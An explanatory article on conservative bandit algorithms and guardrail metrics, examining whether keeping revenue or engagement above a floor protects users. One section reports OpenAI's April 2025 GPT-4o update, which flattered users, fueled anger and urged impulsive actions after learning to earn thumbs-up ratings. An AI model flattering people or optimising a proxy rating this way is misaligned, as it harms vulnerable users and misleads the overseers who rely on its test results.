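# Conservative bandits and guardrail metrics: safe exploration on online platforms

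## What safe exploration means when the system is a population of users

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without doing unacceptable damage. A system that only repeats what already works cannot find out whether something else works better, so it must sometimes try actions with uncertain results. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems in the field, explains that exploration is dangerous because the system takes actions whose consequences it does not understand well. One of its examples is a robot helicopter that abandons an exploratory maneuver when it gets too close to the ground. On an online platform, the untested action is a new page layout, ranking formula or bidding rule, and the platform tries it on live users.

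*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduced the platform version of the problem with an invented company called Zonlex, which earns money from each click on its website. Its engineers have refined the landing page over the years, but the manager suspects that an alternative would earn a good deal more. Zonlex needs cash to keep running and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any time. Standard learning algorithms experiment most at the start, when Zonlex has no reserve to absorb losses. The manager would therefore have to risk revenue to find a better page before having any evidence that the risk is worth taking.

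Two obvious ways to stay within the limit work badly. Zonlex could show new pages to only 10% of its visitors, which would cap the loss at roughly 10% even if those pages earned nothing. But if the best page is only slightly better than the runner-up, telling them apart may take too long, and if the manager stops early, the company may never get the improvement. Zonlex could instead keep the old page until it has earned enough to stay within the limit for the whole planning period, even if the new pages then earn nothing. With a five-year plan and a 10% allowance, the manager would wait four and a half years and explore only in the last six months. Wu and colleagues wanted an algorithm that starts exploring sooner and still never breaks the limit.

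### Bandits, regret and confidence bounds

A bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one option, observes only that option's result, and learns which option is best. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look the same but pay out differently, so researchers call the options arms. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news website as a running example. The site shows each arriving visitor one headline and scores 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The score doesn't show whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different headline, so the site has to try different headlines on different visitors to learn which works best.

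Each headline has a mean reward, the average it would earn over very many visitors, which here is its click rate. The basic model assumes that these means stay fixed and that every visitor is an independent draw from the same population. These assumptions are convenient, but they are strong ones for studying users, because the model leaves out any harm an earlier headline did to a returning visitor.

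The usual yardstick is regret, the reward lost by not having chosen the best option from the start. If $\mu^*$ is the mean reward of the best option and $\mu(a_t)$ the mean reward of the option picked in round $t$, then regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Suppose one headline draws clicks from 6% of visitors and another from 5%. A site that shows the weaker one to a million visitors has a regret of 10,000 clicks. A good algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than the number of visitors, so the average loss per visitor shrinks towards zero. That average shows little about when the losses occur. The simplest approach tries every headline a set number of times and then commits to the winner. It takes its losses at the start, and Slivkins calls its performance in that phase "terrible". Zonlex can run out of cash in the first month, and low regret after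 five years would not prevent that.

To decide what to try next, the algorithm needs to know how far its averages might be off. It uses confidence bounds, upper and lower limits that hold for the true mean with a stated probability. In Slivkins's version, after $n$ showings of a headline the true click rate lies within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n}}$$

of the observed average, with a probability of at least $1 - 2/T^4$. Adding $r$ to the average gives the upper bound and subtracting it gives the lower one. For a site expecting a million visitors, $r$ is about 0.17 after 1,000 showings and 0.017 after 100,000, so a hundred times the data buys ten times the precision. By this formula the intervals around the 5% and 6% headlines would stop overlapping only after some 1.1 million showings of each, which is more visitors than the site has. Sharper formulas for rare events need far fewer, but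 halving the gap between two options still roughly quadruples the data required. That's why Zonlex's cautious little test could drag on.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, a popular family, always pick the option with the highest upper bound on its reward. That bound can be high because the option has done well so far, or because the site has shown it so rarely that it might still turn out to be excellent. The second case worries the manager because it leads the algorithm to favor the options with the least data. A conservative bandit also checks the lower bounds, and explores only when the total reward would stay above the floor even if rewards were as low as those bounds.

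### A/B tests and guardrail metrics

Companies mostly use A/B tests, which randomly split users into a control group that keeps the existing system and a treatment group that gets the change, then compare the two. A user normally stays in the same group across visits. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, illustrate the need for randomization with a case from Microsoft's Office 365. Subscribers who saw more error messages and crashes were less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more errors and also cancel less. Random assignment removes this kind of confusion because users' characteristics don't affect which group they are placed in.

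The same book opens with a test on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in 2012. A developer lengthened the titles of ads by moving a line of text up into them, and within hours an alarm went off because revenue looked too high to be true. It was true. Revenue rose 12%, worth more than 100 million dollars a year in the United States alone. Kohavi and colleagues put just as much weight on a second finding, that the key user-experience metrics did not significantly worsen, since a search engine can always raise revenue for a while by plastering its pages with ads. ("Did not significantly worsen" is weaker than it sounds. It means the test found no clear deterioration, which a small enough test will also report when there is one.)

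Those user-experience measurements served as guardrail metrics, which are quantities that a change must not worsen, separate from the one it is meant to improve. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* gives typical examples, including app startup time, crash rates, customer support contacts, uninstalls, and revenue when the experiment is about something else. A later chapter of *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) divides guardrails into organisational ones, which protect the business, and trust-related ones, which check the experiment itself, for instance by flagging a lopsided split between the groups. A crash-rate guardrail also helps users, but neither category is defined by protecting them. At Airbnb, according to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), guardrails were meant to stop one team from launching a change that improved its own metrics but damaged another team's.

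In most of these systems, a guardrail works more like an alarm than a barrier. At Spotify, when a guardrail metric worsens, the team decides whether the gain elsewhere is worth it. Airbnb sends a change that fails a guardrail to the affected teams for review. *AgentX* (2026) describes a recommender system in which AI agents run and judge experiments. The system blocks severe deterioration outright and escalates moderate signals, but its thresholds serve mainly to flag risks for human review.

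Spotify reports rolling back 42% of its experiments after guardrails detected regressions. The figure includes experiments in which the success metric showed no improvement, so it isn't a rate of harm prevented. Spotify also describes these as bad changes that never reached users, but the treatment groups had already received them, because an A/B test detects harm by exposing some users to it.

Experiments on online platforms expose many people. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, estimates that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, and a regular user of such a platform is probably in several at once.

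### Forbidden states and floors under a total

Engineers who work on robots and vehicles usually mean something stricter by safety. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, write the requirement as $h(x_t) \le 0$ for every time step $t$, where $x_t$ is the state of the system and $h$ is positive in any state that breaks the rules, such as a collision. The condition applies to every policy the system tries while learning and to the final one. The learner must also stay in states from which it can continue safely, because a moving car can't stop instantly to avoid a crash. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives a medical example, a cap on the dose at each step of a treatment. It describes such limits as much harder to satisfy than limits on a total, because they must hold at every step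 under any random outcome.

Zonlex's limit applies to total revenue. With a tolerance $\alpha$ of 10%, the revenue collected so far must be at least $1-\alpha$, or 90%, of what the old page would have collected by the same time. A single bad visit doesn't break this rule if enough other visits make up for it. Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022) also draw the contrast with robotics in *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding*, which covers software at Alibaba that bids in ad auctions for advertisers. In their setting, any bid in any situation counts as safe as long as the total reward over the episode stays high.

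This is reasonable for an advertiser spending a budget, since a good bid in the afternoon makes up for a wasted one in the morning. It is much less reasonable when each round is a different person. Suppose Zonlex's new page fails completely for the 5% of visitors who use screen readers and earns 10% more from everyone else. Total revenue rises by 4.5%, so it stays above the floor and the algorithm gains room for further experiments, even though 5% of visitors can't use the site.

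Robotics research falls on both sides of this distinction. Much work on safe learning for robots limits the expected total of some cost, and *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that such limits can still permit individual violations and mean little if the cost fails to capture the physical hazard. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates that kind of limit from a stricter one, which requires the accumulated cost to stay below the threshold without averaging over runs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) limits the probability that a robot leaves its safe states at any time during a run, and notes that this is not equivalent to limiting expected cost. The form of the limit matters in any safety claim. For example, a robot that breaks a rule once in every run has the same expected number of violations as one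 that breaks it a hundred times in one run out of a hundred, but the chance of a violation in a given run is 100% for the first robot and 1% for the second.

| Promise | What breaks it | What it still permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No forbidden state at any step | A single entry | No violations at all |
| Forbidden states in at most a small share of runs | Too many runs with a violation | Some runs with violations, however bad |
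| Expected total cost below a limit | Too high an average | Individual violations |
| Total reward at least a set fraction of the baseline's | Too low a running total | Any outcome for any user, if others offset it |

The promise in the last row also depends on what the platform was doing before. *Conservative Exploration in Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, the abstract of a workshop talk, defines a policy as safe if it performs at least as well as a baseline, usually the company's current strategy. The permitted shortfall depends on how much risk the system's manager is willing to take, although it is users who get the bad recommendations. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) also uses the company's strategy as the baseline. This makes the existing system safe by definition. If a recommender already harms some of its users, a replacement that does the same harm and earns the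 same money also counts as safe.

### What the evidence has to show

Three practices involve promises of this kind. Researchers have designed conservative bandits for companies like Zonlex that want to look for a better option without a dip in revenue, though Wu and colleagues tested theirs only on simulated data. Engineers explore or retune advertising and ranking systems while keeping performance above a floor. Alibaba's engineers do this to train bidding software in real auctions. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how YouTube's engineers do it to keep secondary metrics from falling when someone changes the ranking model. Product teams at companies such as Spotify and Airbnb use A/B tests with guardrail metrics to decide whether to launch a change.

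For all three, the question is whether keeping a measured quantity above a floor shows that users are safe. The answer would come more easily in the design of ethical medical trials, which Slivkins notes was the original purpose of bandit research. There, the options are treatments and the reward is the patient's health, so a floor under the total reward is at least a floor under the patients' combined health, even if it protects no single patient. Online, the reward is clicks, revenue or time spent, and the experts convened by Sigerson and colleagues agreed that platforms prioritise long-term business outcomes. Before a floor under one of these measures can support a claim that users are safe, someone has to show that the measure falls when people are harmed, and that it falls noticeably even when the harm affects only a few of them.

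## Setting the floor: what must not fall, below what, and over what period

Zonlex's rule is that total revenue at any time must be at least 90% of what the old page would have earned by then. Such a rule needs a quantity (revenue), a baseline (the old page), a tolerance (10%), a period (from the start up to any given moment) and a degree of certainty, which the manager hasn't specified yet. A company can advertise a 10% tolerance and still weaken the rule through any of the other four choices.

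### What must not fall

Most common guardrails belong to one of four classes. A reference guide from the software company Tessl lists them as technical quality, such as response times and crashes; engagement, such as the number of daily users; revenue; and trust, which covers complaints, opt-outs and unsubscribes. Technical quality is the only class the guide justifies by the user's experience. Its reasons for watching the others are that losing engagement is a strategic loss, losing revenue hurts the business directly, and complaints suggest that users may eventually leave.

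| Guardrail | Whose loss it records | Harm it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response times, crashes | Users', directly | Anything a fast, stable system does to them |
| Revenue | The company's | Harm to people who keep paying or never paid |
| Engagement | The company's, and users' only if harm makes them use the product less | Compulsive use, which raises the metric |
| Complaints, opt-outs | That of users who notice a problem and report it | Harm that people don't notice or don't blame on the product |

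Engagement is the weakest of the four as evidence about users, because some kinds of harm, such as compulsive late-night scrolling, increase it. It is also a popular choice. PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained*, a guide from a company that sells experimentation software, gives examples from well-known firms. Netflix's include engagement and retention, Bing's include page load time, and all three of eBay's measure purchases.

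Airbnb counts user experience as its own category of guardrail, alongside key business metrics and strategic priorities, and PostHog describes a test in which this was useful. A team that wanted more bookings stopped showing hosts' house rules at checkout. Bookings rose, but review ratings, which were one of the guardrails, fell. Some guests had probably booked homes with rules they would have objected to and found out later. Ratings are much better evidence of guests' experience than bookings made without the rules in view, because guests give ratings after their stay. However, ratings leave out guests who write no review and neighbors disturbed by a party.

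PostHog's account of the test is second-hand and omits the size of the two effects and Airbnb's decision about the change. InfoQ's report on the guardrail system, based on an account by Airbnb data scientist Tatiana Xifara, doesn't mention the test, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence. According to InfoQ, the system flags about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb stops about five of them after review. The other 20 or so go ahead, so a change that went through the guardrails may have been flagged and launched anyway.

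Each guardrail a company adds makes a false alarm more likely. PostHog calculates that if ten guardrails each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of tests of a change that does nothing will set off at least one. Teams therefore keep the list short. PostHog suggests choosing guardrails by looking at which metrics have stopped experiments in the past. This is practical advice, but it misses harms that nobody has measured.

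### Below what

The baseline is normally whatever the platform is running now, so each launched change becomes part of the baseline for the next test. Suppose the tolerance is 1% and ten launches in a row each lower some guardrail metric by 1%. Every launch passes, but the metric ends up 9.6% below where it started, because $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$. The company could detect this decline by also comparing each change with last year's system, but for a fair comparison it would have to keep running the old system for some users.

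The tolerance determines how much revenue the company can give up to explore. With a tolerance of 10% and a million visitors, Zonlex can give up as much as the old page would earn from 100,000 of them. With a tolerance of one in a million, it can give up only the revenue from a single visitor. Wu and colleagues call the problem "trivially hard" at that extreme, since the company can hardly explore at all.

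A limit on the percentage lost from a total does not limit what any one person loses. If everyone counts equally, a 0.1% average loss can mean that every user loses 0.1%, which nobody would notice. It can also mean that 1% of users lose 10%, or that one user in a thousand loses everything. On a platform with 100 million users, 100,000 people would lose everything in the last case.

Total revenue can hide losses among people who spend little even more than a plain average does, because it weights people by what they spend. If the 1% who lose 10% account for only 0.2% of sales, the total falls by 0.02%. InfoQ reports that Airbnb's thresholds can allow a larger percentage drop in experiments that cover fewer users, so that small experiments don't have to run much longer than large ones. A change that reaches few people may therefore harm each of them more before anyone reviews it.

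The direct remedy is to set a separate floor for each group, such as people who use screen readers, new users or speakers of a particular language. Estimates for small groups are less precise, however. A group that makes up 1% of visitors supplies 1% of the data, so by the formula for confidence bounds the uncertainty about its average is ten times as wide as for all visitors. The company must also know in advance which groups to look at. For harms that don't follow any recorded characteristic, counting the people with a very bad outcome may help more than comparing averages.

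### Over what period

Wu and colleagues define Zonlex's floor by a condition on running totals:

$$X_1(a_1) + \dots + X_t(a_t) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\bigl[X_1(0) + \dots + X_t(0)\bigr] \qquad \text{for every round } t.$$

Here $X_s(i)$ is the reward that option $i$ yields in round $s$, or would have yielded if picked. The algorithm picks option $a_s$ in round $s$, and option 0 is the baseline. The left side is Zonlex's revenue so far, and the right side is the floor. The budget is the left side minus the right, and the floor holds as long as the budget is never negative.

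Zonlex can't observe what the old page would have earned from a visitor who saw a new one. For their main results, Wu and colleagues therefore replace the individual rewards with their means:

$$\mu(a_1) + \dots + \mu(a_t) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \qquad \text{for every round } t,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the old page's mean reward.

This promise is slightly different because it leaves out luck. If unusually few visitors click by chance, Zonlex's actual takings can fall below 90% without breaking it. With heavy traffic, the effect of luck soon becomes small relative to total takings, but it can matter to a manager who is worried about running out of cash in the first week.

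Under a cumulative floor, the surplus from earlier visitors can offset bad results for later ones. Each round with the baseline adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget, so at a tolerance of 10%, showing the old page to nine visitors adds enough to show one visitor a page that earns nothing. A better page adds to the budget faster. After a year with a page that earns 20% more than the old one, the system could show a page that earns nothing for four months and still meet the floor.

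Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, use a stricter form, which applies to each round on its own:

$$r_t \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\, r_{b,t} \qquad \text{for every } t,$$

where $r_t$ is the expected reward of the chosen action in round $t$ and $r_{b,t}$ that of the baseline action. Nothing carries over from one round to the next, so the algorithm can't pay for a terrible choice with earlier good ones. It may still lose up to 10% in every single round. And because $r_t$ is an expected reward, an individual visitor can still come away with nothing, as most visitors to a news site do when they don't click on a headline.

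Zonlex couldn't use the per-round rule because a page that nobody has seen might earn nothing, so the algorithm could never be sure that showing it even once would meet the floor. Lin and Moothedath assume that each action is a list of numbers and that its expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with unknown weights. The algorithm can then blend the baseline action with a small random variation and learn from the result, while changing the expected reward only slightly. This assumption suits small changes to a ranking formula much better than it suits a new landing page.

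The same paper applies the floor to several learning tasks at once, each with its own baseline. If each task represents a group of users, a gain in one group can't offset a loss in another, which addresses much of the problem of averages. The evidence consists of proofs and experiments on simulated data and a public set of movie ratings, so no live users took part.

The loosest option is to check the total only at the end. Zonlex could then earn nothing for the first six months, run the old page for the remaining four and a half years and still pass. Wu and colleagues proved that this freedom barely improves an algorithm's worst-case regret guarantee. In their simulations, however, Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier algorithm that limits losses only over the whole run, had much lower regret because it explored early, though it also broke the floor in the early rounds. A team that reads an A/B test's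 guardrails only on the last day also leaves early losses unchecked.

A middle course is to restart the count every day or every week so that unused slack does not carry over. With a 10% tolerance and steady traffic, a weekly count still permits almost 17 hours of complete failure, but it no longer permits six months of it.

### With what certainty

Because rewards are random, no algorithm can try unknown options and guarantee that every run meets the floor. The guarantee can instead hold in expectation, meaning on average over all possible runs, or with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure.

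A floor in expectation and a floor with high probability do not imply each other. With a tolerance of 10%, a strategy that has a 95% chance of matching the baseline and a 5% chance of earning nothing keeps the floor in expectation, because it earns 95% of the baseline on average. But one in twenty companies that adopt it goes bankrupt. A strategy that earns exactly 90% of the baseline with a probability of 95%, and otherwise nothing, keeps the high-probability floor with $\delta = 0.05$. Its average is only 85.5% of the baseline, because a high-probability floor does not limit how bad the failures are.

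Wu and colleagues show how to get from the high-probability promise to the expected one. They set $\delta = 1/n$ for a run of $n$ rounds and give the algorithm a slightly smaller tolerance, $\alpha' = (\alpha-\delta)/(1-\delta)$. Even if the algorithm earns nothing whenever it fails, its expected total is then at least

$$(1-\delta)(1-\alpha') = 1-\alpha$$

times the baseline's. For a million rounds and a tolerance of 10%, $\alpha'$ is 0.0999991, so this extra protection costs almost nothing in tolerance. It does require a failure probability of one in a million, and hence wider confidence bounds and slower exploration.

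The failure probability $\delta$ usually applies to one experiment. Sigerson and colleagues estimated that large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year. If each one keeps its floor with a probability of 95%, as many as 500 a year may break it. Anyone judging a safety claim therefore needs to know whether $\delta$ covers one experiment or all of them, and which kind of failure it refers to, because a 99.9% guarantee on revenue doesn't limit the probability of harm to users.

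### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that had passed its tests because they measured the wrong quantity. The company withdrew the update within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

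The problem began in training, where OpenAI has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of response more likely. For this update, it added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

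Before the launch, the company ran its usual checks. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. An A/B test with a small number of users, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and usage patterns, also came out well. But the model had been trained on the same kind of ratings and could have simply learned to earn thumbs-ups, so its good ratings were weak evidence that it had become better for people.

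Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no evaluation in its launch process measured it. The company trusted the favorable numbers over a few people's impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

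The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

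Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times. Several candidate versions had reached the A/B test. The winner, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. By then OpenAI had come to treat the share of people who returned daily or weekly as an important measure. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised too lavishly, and employees opened a chat channel about the problem. A floor under daily use would not have stopped HH, because HH raised it. Sycophancy could also be measured, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

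The rollback shows how much a fallback depends on the baseline. OpenAI returned to a version from late March called GG, because going further back would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. HH can't have caused all of these, because it was the default for only a few days. A company that compares each version only with the previous one can undo a bad update and still leave users with a harmful product.

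An average would also have revealed little. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put that at 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms, but even if it had harmed all of these people and they had all stopped using it, the number of users would have dropped by 0.07%, which few guardrails would detect. They may also have kept using it. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including a month-long study of 981 people, those with the worst mental and social outcomes were the heaviest users. It isn't clear whether heavy use led to the bad outcomes or the reverse, but a floor under engagement wouldn't help in either case.

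Counting the affected people directly works much better if there are enough of them. Suppose an update doubles the share of users with such symptoms from 0.07% to 0.14%. With 100,000 users in each test group, about 140 people would have symptoms instead of 70, a difference too large to attribute to chance. With 10,000 in each group, it would be about 14 instead of 7, which could easily be chance.

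In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, invite volunteers to try some models early, and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B test looked good. It had clearly done the first of these by August. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score in training. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on the offline test, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Part of this improvement may repeat the earlier problem with thumbs-ups, because OpenAI again trained on the kind of thing it then tested.

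In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. It had also updated ChatGPT with help from more than 170 mental health experts, which, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), cut the responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. The same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI now had both guardrails against sycophancy and a growth target for the kind of metric that had favored HH.

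Some users lost something they valued when the model changed. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and eight months later its admirers were still campaigning to save it, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Their attachment is a reason to take preferences seriously, but it doesn't show whether the model was good for them. American officials have taken an interest in the same question, and Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on both sycophancy and user retention.

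A more recent launch tested the promise to let bad signs outweigh good A/B results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, includes simulated conversations in which a difficult user talks about self-harm. The share of acceptable responses fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two new models, so the share of unacceptable responses tripled. The scenarios are deliberately hard, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. In online experiments, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It launched the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two results differed.

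This decision was better informed than the one in April 2025, because this time the online experiments measured the harm in question. Whether it was safe depends on how large an increase in that harm the experiments could have detected, and the system card doesn't include that figure.

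## Running a bandit that keeps the floor

Zonlex now has a floor, but it still needs a rule for deciding, for each visitor, when it can show a new page without risking a drop below that floor. Showing the old page always adds to the budget, while showing a new page might use some of it. The rule must specify how much budget to build up before a trial and what to assume about pages that few people have seen.

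### Saving first, exploring later

Wu and colleagues call the obvious method BudgetFirst. It plays the baseline for a fixed number of rounds and then hands over to an ordinary UCB algorithm for good. This is less timid than waiting four and a half years, because BudgetFirst doesn't assume that the new pages will earn nothing. It relies on a proven limit $R$ on how much the UCB algorithm can lose over the whole run compared with the best option. The algorithm can't lose more than $R$ compared with the baseline either, so exploring is safe once the company has saved $R$. Each baseline round saves $\alpha\mu_0$, so the saving takes

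$$t_0 = \frac{R}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

rounds.

Suppose half of all visitors click on the old page, so $\mu_0 = 0.5$, and the tolerance is 10%. (Real click rates are much lower, but these numbers are easy to work with.) Each visitor to the old page then saves 0.05 clicks. For four new pages, a million visitors and a failure probability of 0.0001, $R$ is about 7,000 clicks if the unspecified constant in its formula is 1. Zonlex would have to show the old page to the first 140,000 visitors. If the best new page gets clicks from 60% of visitors, Zonlex would lose 14,000 clicks by waiting, twice what the UCB algorithm might lose. At a tolerance of 1%, it would lose twenty times what the UCB algorithm might, if the run were long enough to save $R$ clicks. BudgetFirst therefore multiplies regret by a factor that grows as the tolerance shrinks.

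Part of this waste comes from the analysis. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that BudgetFirst saves enough for the whole run when it only needs enough for the worst moment. Let $\Delta_0$ be the difference between the best option's mean reward and the baseline's. If the UCB algorithm's regret after $m$ exploring rounds is at most $c\sqrt{m}$, its shortfall against the floor is at most

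$$c\sqrt{m} - (\Delta_0 + \alpha\mu_0)\,m.$$

The square root grows more slowly than the second term, so the shortfall peaks at $c^2/4(\Delta_0+\alpha\mu_0)$ and then shrinks, however long the run. With the same figures as before, Zonlex would need to save for only about 1,600 visitors. But to choose that number in advance, it would have to know $\Delta_0$, which it can learn only by exploring.

### Conservative UCB, step by step

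Wu and colleagues' main algorithm, Conservative UCB, checks the budget before every trial and needs no separate saving period. In each round it does the following.

1. It computes confidence bounds for each of the $K$ new options. After $s$ plays of an option, the bounds lie $\sqrt{2\ln(Ks^3/\delta)/s}$ above and below the average reward so far. The lower bound never goes below zero, because the model assumes that no option has a negative mean. The baseline has been running for years, so the algorithm takes its mean $\mu_0$ as known.
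2. It picks the option with the highest upper bound as its candidate, exactly as an ordinary UCB algorithm would.
3. It computes a pessimistic budget, which values every past play, and the candidate's next play, at the current lower bounds:

$$\xi_t = \sum_{i=0}^{K} N_i\,\ell_i + \ell_J - (1-\alpha)\mu_0 t.$$

4. If $\xi_t$ is zero or more, it plays the candidate.
5. Otherwise it falls back to the baseline for this round and tries again in the next.

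Here $N_i$ is the number of times the algorithm has already played option $i$, $\ell_i$ is that option's current lower bound ($\ell_0 = \mu_0$), and $J$ is the candidate. The algorithm revalues all past plays of an option in every round, so a play that counted as zero when it happened counts for more once further data have raised the option's lower bound.

Wu and colleagues note that, instead of the baseline, the algorithm could fall back on whichever option has the highest lower bound. This is better in practice once a new option has been shown to perform well, though in theory it improves the regret by at most a constant factor.

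### What a trial costs

An unseen page has a lower bound of zero, so the algorithm counts it as getting no clicks, and a trial requires the full nine visits to the old page. In the example, each trial uses 0.45 clicks of the margin above the floor, because the floor rises by that much with each visitor. With a tolerance of 1%, a trial uses 0.495 clicks and each visit to the old page adds only 0.005 to the margin, so a trial requires 99 visits to the old page.

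Each trial of a new page needs fewer baseline plays to offset it as evidence comes in. Suppose $K=4$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, one new page is always the candidate, and its observed average stays at exactly 0.6. For the first 140 or so trials, the lower bound stays at zero and each trial needs the full nine baseline plays. The bound then rises, reaching 0.45 after about 3,100 trials. From then on, the page needs no baseline plays to offset its trials, even on the pessimistic estimate.

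The algorithm stops falling back to the old page well before that. After about 800 trials, each further trial raises the value of all the earlier ones by enough to offset its own shortfall. By then Zonlex has shown the old page about 2,000 times, and it never needs to again. Zonlex loses about 200 clicks on those visits because the new page was better all along.

| Case | Trials until the lower bound clears the floor | Baseline plays needed |
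| --- | --- | --- |
| Means 0.5 and 0.6, tolerance 10% | 3,100 | 2,000 |
| The same, with a tighter confidence formula | 790 | 580 |
| The same as the first row, but with a tolerance of 1% | 6,700 | 31,000 |
| Means 0.05 and 0.06, tolerance 10% | 440,000 | 300,000 |

The tighter formula in the second row, also from Wu and colleagues, shortens this phase by almost three quarters. It is worth considering early in setting up such a system because it leaves the floor's guarantee unchanged. The last row uses the more realistic click rates from the headline example. It overstates the length of the phase, because the formula allows for much noisier rewards than clicks at a 5% rate. Even so, a site with modest traffic could spend months in this phase.

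A starting reserve can shorten the initial period of baseline plays. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) describes a version that adds this reserve directly to the budget. In the first row of the table, a reserve of about 100 clicks would remove the need for any baseline plays. The reserve allows the bandit to lose 100 clicks more than the floor permits, but it doesn't make the estimates more certain. The paper gives no budget credit for data from before the start. If it did, a year of past clicks on the old page, at a tolerance of 10%, would allow the bandit to go more than a month without any clicks.

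The algorithm can keep revenue above the floor while showing many visitors a broken page. Suppose a new page is broken and nobody can click on it. The algorithm drops the page in favor of the baseline only when the page's upper bound falls below 0.5, which happens after 214 visitors have seen it. Revenue never falls below 90% of the old page's, but an engineer watching the logs would probably have pulled the new page after twenty visitors.

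### The guarantee and its price

The floor guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, however bad the new options are. With that probability, all the confidence intervals contain the true means in every round. The true budget is then at least as large as the pessimistic one, and the algorithm never explores when the pessimistic budget would be negative. The guarantee covers only mean rewards, so actual rewards can still fall below the floor by chance.

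For regret over $n$ rounds, Wu and colleagues proved a bound of

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}\right),$$

where $L$ is a factor that grows only logarithmically with $n$. An ordinary UCB algorithm already has the first term. The second is the price of the floor, and it is added to the regret where BudgetFirst's price multiplies it.

When the algorithm falls back to the baseline for the last time, the pessimistic budget must be too low, so the savings from all earlier baseline plays are smaller than the apparent losses from exploring. Those losses can't grow indefinitely. If an option is worse than the best one by $\Delta_i$, the algorithm tries it at most about $4L/\Delta_i^2$ times before the option's upper bound drops too low. If an option earns more than the floor requires, its apparent loss after $m$ trials is a multiple of $\sqrt{m}$ minus a multiple of $m$, which peaks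 and then shrinks, as in the improved analysis of BudgetFirst. The number of baseline plays therefore has a limit that barely depends on the length of the run.

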